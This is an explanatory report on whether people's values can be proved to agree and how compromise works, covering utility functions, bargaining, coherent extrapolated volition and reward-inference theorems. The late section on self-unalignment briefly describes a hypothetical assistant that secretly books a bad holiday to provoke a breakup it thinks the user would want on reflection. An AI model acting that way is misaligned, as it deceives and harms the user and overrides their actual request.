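# Whether human values can be shown to agree, and how people compromise when they conflict

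## What it means for values to agree, and what a compromise is

Human values are the things people care about for their own sake, such as honesty, a child's happiness or being left alone, together with how much they care about each. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study how far different people's values agree, and what people can do where they don't. This became a practical question for engineers when companies set out to build AI systems that act on "human values", a phrase that implies there is one set of values to act on. Some writers hold that nobody can prove that even two people value the same things, yet people marry, trade and run towns together. The four main views of what to do when values conflict are hard to compare until a few ordinary words are defined.

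Suppose two parents, Maya and Tom, have to choose a school for their daughter Lena. Maya wants Hillcrest, a selective school forty minutes away, because she values academic achievement. Tom wants the local school, where Lena's friends are going, because he cares more about her growing up among neighbours. After three weeks of argument they choose Park Road, a decent school a short bus ride away. Lena starts there in September, although neither parent thinks it is the best choice.

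### Values, beliefs and interests

Maya and Tom have different values, but that is only part of their disagreement. Maya believes that Hillcrest's exam results come from good teaching, while Tom believes they come from admitting able children. That is a disagreement about a fact, and a good enough study could settle it. Tom would also have to drive to Hillcrest, which would take an hour every morning, so he has an interest in the outcome, meaning that it would benefit or burden him personally. If a study settled the factual question and a neighbour offered to do the driving, whatever Maya and Tom still disagreed about would be a difference in values, or what they care about.

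In 1944, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, calling them disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. One of his examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, is a boy who accepts everything his mother tells him about the dangers of football but still wants to play. More often, the two kinds of disagreement occur together. A union and a company that argue over wages want different things, and they may also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen or what the company can afford. Stevenson pointed out that such a dispute can end before all the facts are settled, if both sides realize that the answers would not change what they want.

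Interests and values can also differ. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes a person's interest, meaning what is objectively best for that person, from values, which the paper describes roughly as facts about what is good or bad and about what ought to be promoted. Stealing may be in my interest and still be wrong. Gabriel also distinguishes value itself from people's beliefs about it, and holds that in practice designers could align an AI only with the beliefs. In this report, "values" means whatever a person cares about for its own sake, moral or not, so the word describes the person rather than what is in fact good. Räikkä (2025), in *When Is It Hard to Compromise?*, uses "interest" differently from Gabriel, for whatever raises a person's chances of getting what they want, which ties a person's interests to their values.

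People who share the same values and have all the relevant evidence can still disagree. In one of Räikkä's examples, two doctors know all the relevant studies and want the same patient to recover, but disagree about which of two medicines works better. Persistent disagreement is therefore weaker evidence of different values than it seems.

### Putting numbers on what people want

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes a person prefers. Suppose Maya's gives 10 to Hillcrest, 7 to Park Road with a lift from a neighbour, 6 to Park Road by bus, 3 to the local school, and 0 to whatever leftover place the council assigns if the parents miss the deadline.

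If the numbers only record Maya's ranking, 10, 9, 8, 1 and 0 would work just as well, because they put the five outcomes in the same order. To make the gaps between the numbers meaningful, economists ask about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Economists can score the best outcome 10 and the worst 0, then look for the gamble between those two that Maya finds exactly as good as Park Road with a lift. If it is a 70% chance of Hillcrest and a 30% chance of the leftover place, Park Road with a lift scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The choice of 0 and 10 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If all of Maya's numbers were multiplied by 5 and increased by 20, they would still describe the same preferences.

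These numbers summarise how Maya would choose, and need not correspond to anything in her head. Arbital's *Utility function* uses ice-cream prices to illustrate that the same visible choices can fit more than one utility function. Having a utility function also doesn't make someone selfish or a utilitarian. Maya's could give most of its weight to strangers.

"We both value health" can mean that two people rank things the same way, with health above money. It can also mean, more strongly, that they give health the same weight. The difference shows up when they have to trade health for money. Suppose one person counts a unit of health as worth 2 units of money and another counts it as worth 10. Both put health first, but if a job uses up one unit of health and pays five extra units of money, the first person gains the equivalent of 3 units of money by taking it, while the second loses the equivalent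 of 5.

Or it can mean that each of them wants their own health. Two patients may have the same ranking and the same weights and still fight over the last dose of a medicine. Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), made this point by joking that Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V wished for exactly the same thing, Milan. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* explains that philosophers separate aims common to everyone from aims distinct for each person. They often call the distinct kind "agent-relative", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* warns that writers draw that distinction in several incompatible ways. Here it is enough to write the outcomes out in full. "I get the dose" picks out a different outcome for each patient, and the two patients rank those outcomes in opposite orders.

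### Four claims about agreement

Two agents' values are aligned when each would endorse what the other's values recommend, over a stated range of situations. The range matters because agents whose values stay the same can agree in one situation and disagree in another. Suppose Maya's sister Ruth ranks the schools exactly as Maya does, but with the numbers 10, 9, 8, 1 and 0. As long as the choice is between definite places, Maya could let Ruth decide and never regret it. Now suppose that Hillcrest draws lots, so that applying there means a 75% chance of a place and otherwise the council's leftovers. Maya would apply, since the expected value of 7.5 is more than the 7 she gives Park Road. Ruth would choose Park Road, which she values at 9. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) accounts for this dependence by modelling misalignment as something that varies with the population, the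 subject in question and the agents' preferences between possible outcomes.

Four different claims tend to hide behind the statement that two people "share the same values":

1. Their values are identical. Apart from the choice of scale, they have the same utility function over every outcome and every gamble. This is false of Maya and Ruth.
2. Their values are close enough for some purpose. Ruth can choose between definite school places at no cost to Maya, and with the 75% lottery her caution costs Maya half a point.
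3. There is good evidence that their values are identical, or close enough. Maya has never seen Ruth's numbers, but she has watched Ruth make choices for Lena for ten years and would have made nearly all of them herself.
4. Someone can prove it. The conclusion follows from stated assumptions, with no room for bad luck in the evidence. This is what "provably aligned" means.

Research on AI has had to distinguish these claims, because an engineer who wants to test a machine's values must say what would count as a pass. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) call a robot exactly aligned with a human if every course of action that is best by the robot's values is also best by the human's. The two sets of values need not be identical, since infinitely many sets of values can recommend the same behaviour. The definition covers every best course of action because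 a machine that has no preferences would otherwise pass. All behaviour is equally good by such a machine's values, so it might do what the human wants today and something else tomorrow.

Brown and colleagues set a tolerance, ε, for values that agree only approximately. Let V*(s) be the most a person could get, by their own values, starting from situation s, and let V(s) be what they get when the robot acts. The robot is aligned to within ε if V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every s. They treat the strength of the evidence separately, by limiting how often a misaligned robot may pass the test and how often an aligned one may fail it. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi also separates closeness from certainty in a definition for many agents, who must come within ε of agreement with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A small ε means that the values are close, and a small δ means that agreement within that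 margin is likely, but either can be small without the other.

Whether we can prove that two people's values agree depends on what we may assume. We can prove that Maya and Ruth are aligned over definite places, but only because the example gives their numbers and assumes they act on them. We have no such numbers for real people, and a commenter under the forum post *Why the AI Alignment Problem Might Be Unsolvable* therefore concludes that values are too hard to observe for there to be an "air tight proof" that one agent's values are aligned with another's.

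Even if no two people are provably aligned, some may still be aligned, just as two sealed envelopes can hold the same sum of money although nobody may open them. The lack of proof is no reason to think that people's values differ or that they match. Showing that they conflict takes a separate argument, based on what people want and do. The post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) claims that humans are in fact not aligned with each other at any level of organisation above the individual. Ordinary evidence could count against that claim, but it could not refute the claim that alignment is unprovable, because even good evidence is not proof.

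### Compromise, and what it is not

In a compromise, each side accepts an arrangement although it prefers another, and neither changes its values. Räikkä gives three conditions: both sides make concessions, both do so voluntarily, and the deal does not fully resolve their disagreement. The sale of a flat illustrates the last condition. The buyer and seller have compromised if they sign at a price that the seller thinks is a little low and the buyer thinks is a little high. If they instead discuss the state of the flat until both think that same price is correct, they have not compromised, because they no longer disagree. The contract is the same in both cases, so an outsider may not be able to tell whether they compromised.

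People reach a consensus when they end up convinced that the chosen option is the best one. Zanetti (2011), in *Justice, Peace and Compromise*, notes that in a compromise each side supports the chosen option only as long as the other side keeps up its opposition. For example, if Tom dropped his objection tonight, Maya would call Hillcrest in the morning.

Convergence means that people's *values* become the same through information, argument or reflection, and people can reach a consensus without it. Suppose a study convinced Maya that Hillcrest adds nothing to the results of a child like Lena. She might then agree with Tom that the local school is best, and they would have a consensus about schools. But she would still care more about achievement than he does, and that difference would matter again when Lena chose a university.

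If Tom simply gives in and Lena goes to Hillcrest, he has surrendered. For Räikkä and Zanetti, a compromise requires concessions from each side. The concessions don't have to be equal, and Räikkä accepts that many compromises are unfair and that one party is often much stronger. But not every unequal exchange is a compromise. In Zanetti's example, a slave who works an extra day to escape a beating has not compromised with anyone.

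Some things people associate with compromise are optional. The philosopher Fabian Wendt points out that the parties need not act from self-interest or bargain; it is enough that each regards the arrangement as second-best. Maya and Tom might have settled on Park Road in five minutes out of regard for each other. Kirshner (2018) goes further and holds that compromise is part of what makes a loving partnership, so that friends would have reason to worry about a couple who settled every hard choice by bargaining. Some writers keep the word for matters of great importance and call the rest "deals", but the broad sense, which includes haggling over a flat, is more useful here. People also speak of compromising with themselves when they trade off two things they want, a usage Räikkä (2024) examines in *Intra-Personal Compromises*, but here a compromise always has at least two parties.

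Meeting in the middle is only the simplest form of compromise. In Zanetti's example, a town divided over whether to build an opera house or a sports complex can build a small theatre and a football stadium. Compromise is harder when the parties disagree about right and wrong. German law, as Zanetti describes it, treats abortion in the first three months as illegal but exempts it from punishment, and requires counselling beforehand. Liberals had to accept the time limit and the counselling, and conservatives had to give up an outright ban. Some critics call the result incoherent. Meeting in the middle is also not always sensible. Räikkä imagines two doctors who each favour a different good treatment for a heart patient. Every option between the two is riskier than either, so one doctor should give way.

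### Better for both, and what happens without a deal

The table adds Tom's numbers to Maya's, again with 10 for his favourite outcome and 0 for his least favourite.

| Outcome | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Hillcrest | 10 | 2 |
| Park Road, with a lift from a neighbour | 7 | 7 |
| Park Road, by bus | 6 | 6 |
| Local school | 3 | 10 |
| No deal: the council's leftover place | 0 | 0 |

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off by their own judgment and no one worse off. Moving from the bus to the neighbour's lift is one, since both parents gain a point, so they have no reason to settle for the bus. Moving from Park Road to Hillcrest is not, because Maya gains and Tom loses. Ruling out the bus leaves three agreements, and no switch between them is a Pareto improvement. The test can therefore rule out wasteful agreements but can't choose among the rest. It also counts only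 the people in the table, which leaves out Lena, and a change that suits both her parents could still make her miserable.

The bottom row is the disagreement point, which is what each parent gets if they reach no deal. Both parents do better under every agreement in the table, so they have a reason to settle. Suppose the council's leftover places are instead at a school Maya rather likes, worth 4 to her on the same scale. She would now prefer no deal to the local school, so Tom can no longer get it by holding out. Maya's bargaining position has improved because failing to agree would be less bad for her, even though neither parent's values nor the local school has changed.

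Each parent's scale was fixed separately, so one of Maya's points need not equal one of Tom's. Adding up the rows gives Park Road with a lift 14 points, the local school 13 and Hillcrest 12, but ranking the options by these totals requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains or loses more than another.

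## Four views of what to do about conflicting values

Writers disagree about what to do when values conflict and nobody has numbers like Maya's and Tom's. Some hold that nobody can show that two people's values agree, so anyone who appeals to "human values" should say whose. Others think that people share underlying values even when they quarrel, or would come to share them if they knew more and thought for longer. Still others say that people don't need shared values as long as they can trade with each other and live under the same laws. Utilitarians and some writers on AI believe that one compromise is best for everyone taken together and that somebody could work out what it is.

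### Nobody can show that values agree

The forum commenter who denied that there could be an airtight proof of alignment accepts that human preferences conflict, which people often give as a reason no AI could serve humanity. But the commenter thinks engineers would fail before they reached that problem, because they can't observe values well enough to establish that a machine shares those of even one person. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* quotes others who are nearly as pessimistic. Eric Drexler doubts that anyone could define human values in a way that most people would accept, and Roman Yampolskiy thinks they are too inconsistent and changeable for anyone to program into a machine.

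The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argues that people underestimate how sharply values conflict. In one of his examples, antinatalists such as David Benatar think the ideal number of future sentient beings is zero, while many classical utilitarians think it is very large. Choosing a number halfway between would not help much, because Benatar would still think that future contained billions of lives that should never have begun. Vinding adds that even one person's present preferences leave most future choices open. He still thinks people can agree on rules for their machines and institutions. But he thinks the closest those rules could come to expressing a common human will is a compromise between people who strongly disagree.

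Conflict also arises within small groups. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller imagines a household robot that serves a mother, a father, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. It can't please all of them all the time. Miller also imagines an AI that advises an American platoon. The Pentagon bought it to win battles with few avoidable casualties, but the lieutenant and sergeants it learns from have their own careers, families and attitudes to risk, and so do the ordinary soldiers. A few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians are also on the battlefield. Miller asks whether an AI "aligned with humans" should serve whoever bought it, whoever uses it most, whoever it affects most, or whoever is most likely to sue.

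Many of these are conflicts of interest, which could exist between people with similar values. Miller doesn't expect them to disappear, because evolution preserves self-interest as long as living things reproduce and compete for limited resources. But he also thinks values differ more than people realise, since most people spend their time with others who think as they do. One exception, he says, is that most people in most cultures agree that murder is worse than assault, assault worse than theft, and theft worse than voluntary trade.

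### People share values underneath, or would come to share them

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), proposes that an extremely powerful AI should act on the volition of humanity. Roughly, it would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. To see what "volition" means here, suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is to have box B, and a friend who knew where the diamond was would not be helping him by handing him box A.

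Fred needs only more knowledge to choose the right box. In another example, he decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that he is protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If he became that person, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky includes the condition about growing up together because people form their opinions in company. Predicting what each person would conclude alone would leave out social influences that make people kinder.

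Such predictions may fail, and Yudkowsky names three measures of the difficulty. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's eventual wishes are, and "muddle" is how much they contradict each other. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as they are today. Strong, clear wishes count for more, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky first suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, but in the same essay he made this rule optional because he wanted people to be able to replace the programmers' rules with better ones.

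Yudkowsky expects some agreement because people can be wrong about their own morality. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), he imagines that Bob thinks abortion is wrong and Sally thinks it is right. Bob may be mistaken about what a fetus can perceive, or may have decided what counts as a person while confused about consciousness. He may also have rejected his Christian upbringing as a guide to morality, yet still be influenced by it when he weighs the arguments. Bob and Sally each believe that most people would agree with them after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. Yudkowsky admits that their underlying standards might differ, but considers that an extreme thing to say of another human being. He would reserve the statement "We have nothing to argue about, we are only different optimization processes" for something like an imaginary machine that cares only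 about making paperclips.

The proposal does not require people to agree about everything. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, supposes that nearly everyone would object to being made into paperclips but that people would never agree on pizza toppings. In that case, the AI should protect people from being made into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. Sometimes, though, it can't leave the choice to each person. If two people ask for juice and a helper can bring only one kind, the helper should look for a kind that both like. Failing that, Arbital suggests compromising on a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, with a coin toss to decide who gets their way.

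Arbital also argues that people who disagree about values could agree to use this method. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron would both reject a figure halfway between their own, but they can agree on an experiment, since each expects it to prove them right. Similarly, before any of them knows the answer, rivals could agree to let an AI work out what everyone would want on reflection. Yudkowsky thinks it "quite unlikely" that there is a single moral theory for everyone to find. If human wishes turn out to be too chaotic to predict, he wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

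The British philosopher Derek Parfit hoped for agreement between moral theories. He ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by observing that non-religious ethics was very young and that nobody could yet tell whether people would all come to agree, as they do in mathematics, so it was "not irrational to have high hopes". In *On What Matters* (2011) he tried to show that three rival traditions already reach the same conclusions. Consequentialists judge rules by their results, followers of Kant ask which rules everyone could rationally choose, and contractualists ask which rules nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit combined them in what he called the Triple Theory. As The New York Review of Books explains the theory, right and wrong depend on the rules that would have the best overall consequences if people generally accepted them. Everyone has reason to consent to those rules, and it would be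 unreasonable to reject them.

Parfit compared the three traditions to people climbing one mountain from different sides. This mattered to him because he thought we should at least doubt our own views when other people hold conflicting ones and we have no reason to think we are more likely to be right (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*). In the earlier book, he had also allowed that only part of ethics might have true answers, in which case people could agree about that part but never about the rest. Even if the theories agree, people's values will converge only if people come to care about what the best theory recommends.

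### People can do without shared values

The neighbour who drives Lena to Park Road may not care about exam results or friendships, and may do it for petrol money. The economist Robin Hanson thinks most peaceful dealings between strangers are like this. His *Seek Peace, Not Values* replies to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would be a disaster by human standards, even if it was merely indifferent to some things people care about. Hanson answers that people have the same reasons to fear such machines as to fear foreigners, and that differences in values account for little of the danger.

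He argues that some of the fear is inherited from our distant ancestors, who could keep the peace only with people they knew, who looked, talked and acted as they did. Since then, people have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between very different parties as long as they know what behaviour to expect from each other and someone can translate their languages. War and theft remain dangers, but people protect themselves mostly by making commitments and monitoring one another's important actions.

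People also fear that richer outsiders will outbid them for scarce things, such as houses with a sea view. Shared values make this conflict worse, because newcomers who preferred mountains would not compete for those houses. The two patients who both wanted the last dose of medicine were also in conflict because they valued the same thing.

Hanson has also compared choosing what kind of AI to live with to choosing a new country. Someone who had to emigrate would want to know whether anyone in the new country would pay for their skills, whether the things they like were cheap there, and whether they would be safe from robbery. They would probably not choose by looking up a country's answers in the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. If machines became far more capable than people, humans would be more like retired emigrants, who have few skills to sell and mainly need the locals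 to respect their property. Hanson does not claim that values make no difference, but he thinks that worrying about them distracts people from more useful work, such as making sure humans and machines live under the same laws and have many interests in common.

Katja Grace, who writes about the future of AI, replied that this depends on what the shared values are. If you and I each want only our own pleasure, it matters little to me whether you get yours from croquet or from something I also enjoy. But you might care whether *I* get what I want, and in principle that would be much better for me than trading with you. Grace asks readers to compare what they gain from trading with the world economy to what they would gain if everyone in it wanted above all to please them. A neighbour who drives Lena for money may stop for a better offer, but one who is fond of her probably won't.

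Even so, Grace agrees with Hanson that law deserves more of the attention. Her reason, which is close to the forum commenter's, is that outsiders can check whether someone keeps a simple rule much more easily than they can tell what that person's values are. A company that sets out to make cheap red paint may pollute a river, because its customers paid for paint and not for clean water. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether the company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and could hardly ever find out whether its policy on breaks is the best one by some agreed set of values. So people control companies with laws, even though they judge a partner by their values. Grace makes an exception for an AI that became so powerful, so quickly, that only its maker had any influence over it, because its values would then matter most.

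### A best compromise exists

Even with laws and markets, people still have to decide which laws to have. The utilitarian tradition, whose best-known founders are Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, holds that people should choose whatever produces the most total happiness, counting everyone's equally. Many later utilitarians count the satisfaction of preferences instead, so that Maya's wish for Lena to do well at school matters even if it makes nobody happier. Either way, a conflict of values becomes a question about how much each person would gain or lose. Under the sum rule, which picks the option with the highest total utility, Lena would go to Park Road with a lift.

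This method is appealing because it is impartial. Neither parent's gain counts for more because of who they are, and each can see why the other's loss matters. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sidgwick argued that people who rely on moral intuition would arrive at utilitarianism if they applied their own method rigorously, using only principles they already accepted. He found no such argument that would persuade an egoist. In the twentieth century, the economist John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about rational choice.

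A less demanding argument appears in the replies to Miller's question, under *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*. A commenter whom Miller addresses as Charlie is happy for ordinary AI products to serve whoever buys them, but worries about an AI powerful enough to shape everyone's future. Charlie argues that such an AI could still do a lot of good, because the world could be better in ways that would please almost everyone. If someone is dying of cancer, for instance, Charlie thinks the question of whether to save them is straightforward. Some wishes, such as the wish to dominate others, will always conflict with someone else's, and Charlie would have the AI do the good that is possible despite this. Its designers could start with their own idea of broadly shared human values, correct it by asking a random sample of people, and keep revising it as the AI observed and dealt with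 others.

Miller accepted the principle but doubted that it would achieve much in practice. He pointed out that governments can't even agree to spend significant sums on research into longer lives, and that billions of people believe death is natural, good and necessary. They might see an AI that abolished ageing as evil. When another commenter said that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death, Miller replied that some groups do want humanity to die out.

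Charlie's argument rests on much weaker assumptions than the utilitarian one. A cure for cancer is close to a Pareto improvement, so nobody has to measure one person's gain against another's. But the same argument can't be used to decide whether a government should spend its next million on cancer or on schools, since either choice disappoints somebody. That decision requires a standard for judging one compromise better than another. One reader of Yudkowsky's essays suggested looking for a "best-fit" morality, the one with the least total disagreement with a population of well-informed people.

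### Where the views part

These positions overlap. Vinding and Arbital both turn to compromise when wishes conflict, and Grace values both affection and law. The remaining disagreements concern five questions.

One difference between the views is how much they require anyone to know about other people's values. Yudkowsky's proposal needs a model of each person good enough to predict what they would think after learning much more, and a utilitarian needs to know how strongly each person feels, on a common scale. Hanson's approach needs far less, because people can trade without explaining why they want what they buy. If values are hard to observe, that favours law and trade.

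It also matters whether people's values would converge if they had every relevant fact and unlimited time to think. Maya and Tom might come to want the same school for the same reasons, or they might only understand their disagreement better. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has doubts about convergence. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do too, and they argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that today's widespread agreement on goods such as health gives reason to expect only limited kinds of convergence.

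A third question is how well bargaining, markets, votes and courts already work. Hanson's argument is strongest where everyone has something to offer and legal protection. The civilians near Miller's platoon may have neither. If existing arrangements regularly fail people like them, looking for a better compromise is more worthwhile.

"Best overall" may also have no definite meaning. If each of Tom's points stood for twice as much as one of Maya's, the local school would beat Park Road with a lift by 23 to 21, and nothing in the parents' choices shows what the right exchange rate is. People also disagree about who counts. A commenter on Arbital points out that one person might give equal weight to everyone now alive, another to every human who has ever lived, and a rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence. The commenter sees no obvious option that everyone would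 agree on.

Finally, even if a best compromise exists, an AI might not be able to find it, and people might not be able to trust the AI to apply it. Arbital describes coherent extrapolated volition as much too difficult for a first attempt at a superhuman AI, and uses the ancient Greeks to illustrate one of the problems. If they had built such a machine and looked at its plans before letting it act, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle, and overruled it. If they had refused to look, they might not have discovered a fault until the machine had destroyed their world.

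## Can it be proved that two people share the same values?

Maya has watched her sister Ruth for ten years and thinks they care about the same things. The forum commenter who ruled out an airtight proof would tell her that watching can never establish it. In steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody observes another person's values directly. Maya can only see what Ruth does and hear what she says.
2. Any record of what a person does and says fits more than one set of values.
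3. So Ruth's record doesn't prove which values she has, and Maya's record doesn't prove which values Maya has.
4. So no pair of records proves that two people's values match.

Step 2 covers speech because talking is a kind of behavior. Ruth may say she loves vegetables because she does, because she wants Maya's approval, or because she mistakenly thinks she does. Introspection doesn't help much either, because even if Maya knew her own values perfectly, she would still have to infer Ruth's from what Ruth says and does. Few people would dispute the first step, and the last two follow from the others, so the argument depends on the second.

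### Salad and cake

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, expressed the second step mathematically. They describe a person by a hidden reward function and a hidden planner. The reward function R, the AI researcher's version of a utility function, gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns those numbers into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, habits and mistakes. Together they produce a policy π, a rule for what the person does in every situation, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer p and R from it.

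Suppose Ruth has lunch with Maya every Friday and always picks salad over cake. At least three explanations fit.

| What Ruth wants | Value of salad | Value of cake | How she chooses | What she eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest value | Salad |
| Cake | −1 | 1 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Salad |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Takes salad whatever the values are | Salad |

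The second row describes someone who wants cake and pursues it as badly as possible. In symbols, if the pair (p, R) fits Ruth's behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π, as in the third row.

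Observing more of Ruth's lunches wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, including one where the cake is free and the salad costs a week's wages. The theorem also means that different behaviour doesn't prove a difference in values. Tom always picks cake, but he could have exactly the same values as Ruth and a different planner.

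When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a few extra characters, so the backward cake lover is about as simple as the salad lover. The third row is simpler than any realistic account of Ruth. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and the third row contains hardly anything else, because it only lists the behaviour and adds that she wants nothing. A realistic account also has to specify where she makes each kind of mistake, and how large it is. For example, in one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate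 than for wine.

The result about minus signs holds for any reasonable programming language, although someone could rig a language to make the right answer the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that realistic accounts are always more complicated than silly ones.

A wrong guess could seriously harm the person it is meant to help. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues considers a helper who doesn't know which reward function is right. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

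People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation. One might be that a woman who always picks salad isn't trying to get cake. But when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied a puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers.

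Researchers can also study the planner separately by watching people do tasks where the goal is obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions a study that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they wanted to avoid hitting obstacles. This is still an assumption about what drivers want, but a very safe one.

### What sensible choices reveal

Suppose Maya assumes that Ruth pursues what she wants sensibly. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much Maya could then learn about Ruth's values from an unlimited supply of different kinds of evidence.

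If Ruth never makes a mistake, her choices reveal which option she likes best but not by how much. Maya can learn more if Ruth sometimes makes mistakes. In a standard model of noisy choice, the odds that a person picks one option over another are e^(β(a − b)) to 1, where a and b are the values of the two options and β measures how reliably the person picks the one they value more. If Ruth picks salad over cake nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1, so β times the gap in value is ln 9, or about 2.2. If she picks salad over soup six times in ten, β times that gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. The gap in value between salad and cake is therefore more than five times the gap between salad and soup. This only works if Ruth's mistakes follow the formula, and Skalse and colleagues warn that real people are unlikely to fit such models perfectly.

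Choices between gambles also reveal the gaps, apart from the arbitrary choice of scale, as they did for Maya's school scores. But some differences never show up in anyone's choices. Suppose the sisters often walk through a park to a café. Maya cares only about the coffee. Ruth also enjoys reaching the park, but is equally sorry to leave it. On any walk that ends at the café, Ruth's two feelings cancel out, so the sisters always choose the same route. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that no statistical method can detect such differences from behaviour, because the data would be identical either way. So even if both sisters choose perfectly, their choices can't prove that their values are identical.

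For many purposes this doesn't matter. If Maya only wants to choose a walk for both of them, she doesn't need to know how Ruth feels about the park. Skalse and colleagues treat an ambiguity as harmless when every set of values that fits the evidence leads to the same result in the task.

An ambiguity that was harmless can become serious when circumstances change. Suppose people who order salad at Ruth's work canteen sit at a long table, where she is equally likely to end up next to a friend or a stranger. Lunch there is worth 5 to her on average, but it might be worth 5 whoever she sits with, 10 with a friend and 0 with a stranger, or 0 with a friend and 10 with a stranger. We can't tell which from her choices, because she only ever chooses an even chance of each. If the canteen rearranges its tables so that salad eaters always sit with strangers, the same lunch could be worth 5, 0 or 10.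 Skalse and colleagues prove that a broad class of evidence, including records of behaviour, places no limit on this kind of error. Wherever an action has different odds in the new setting, the values inferred from that evidence could be anything.

The theorem assumes that rewards can vary with what happens after an action, as they do at the long table. Evidence from more than one setting can also narrow the possibilities. If Ruth's lunch were worth 8 on average at a second canteen, where she sat with a friend 80% of the time, the only values that fit both canteens would be 10 with a friend and 0 with a stranger. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof of a similar point, that if the settings differ enough, predictions can carry over to new ones even though some of the person's rewards remain unknown. Maya could also ask Ruth which lunch she prefers,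 provided Maya trusts the answer.

All of this assumes that people discount the future at a steady rate, but many don't seem to. Someone might take £10 today over £11 tomorrow, but wait the extra day for £11 if both payments were a month away. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that such people's behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to work out which plan would be best by their own preferences.

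### People who disagree with themselves

*The self-unalignment problem*, a forum post, questions whether Ruth has a single, fixed set of values, as assumed so far. In its simple model, a person has several parts that want different things, a shared picture of the world, and a process that turns the parts' wishes into action. One part of Ruth wants cake and another wants to be healthy, and on Fridays the healthy part wins. "What Ruth wants" could then mean what each part wants, what the process produces, or what a better process would produce.

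One question in the post is whether people are even aligned with themselves. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to help them get more done at work. The assistant could succeed by making them care less about everything else they value, such as friends, family, sport and art. Acting on what someone would want after reflection, rather than what they asked for, can also go wrong. In another of the post's examples, someone asks for help choosing a holiday with their partner. The assistant works out that, after years of reflection, this person would want to leave the partner, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a fight.

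This makes it hard to say what it would mean for two people's values to match, let alone prove that they do. The parts of Maya and Ruth might want exactly the same things, but Maya's love of cake might win more often than Ruth's. Whether the sisters then share the same values depends on which of the three meanings we choose.

People's answers also change over time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many children depended on them, how many years of life they stood to gain and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 pairs. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled order so people wouldn't remember them. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same pair about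 6–20% of the time. They were least consistent on the pairs with the most trade-offs.

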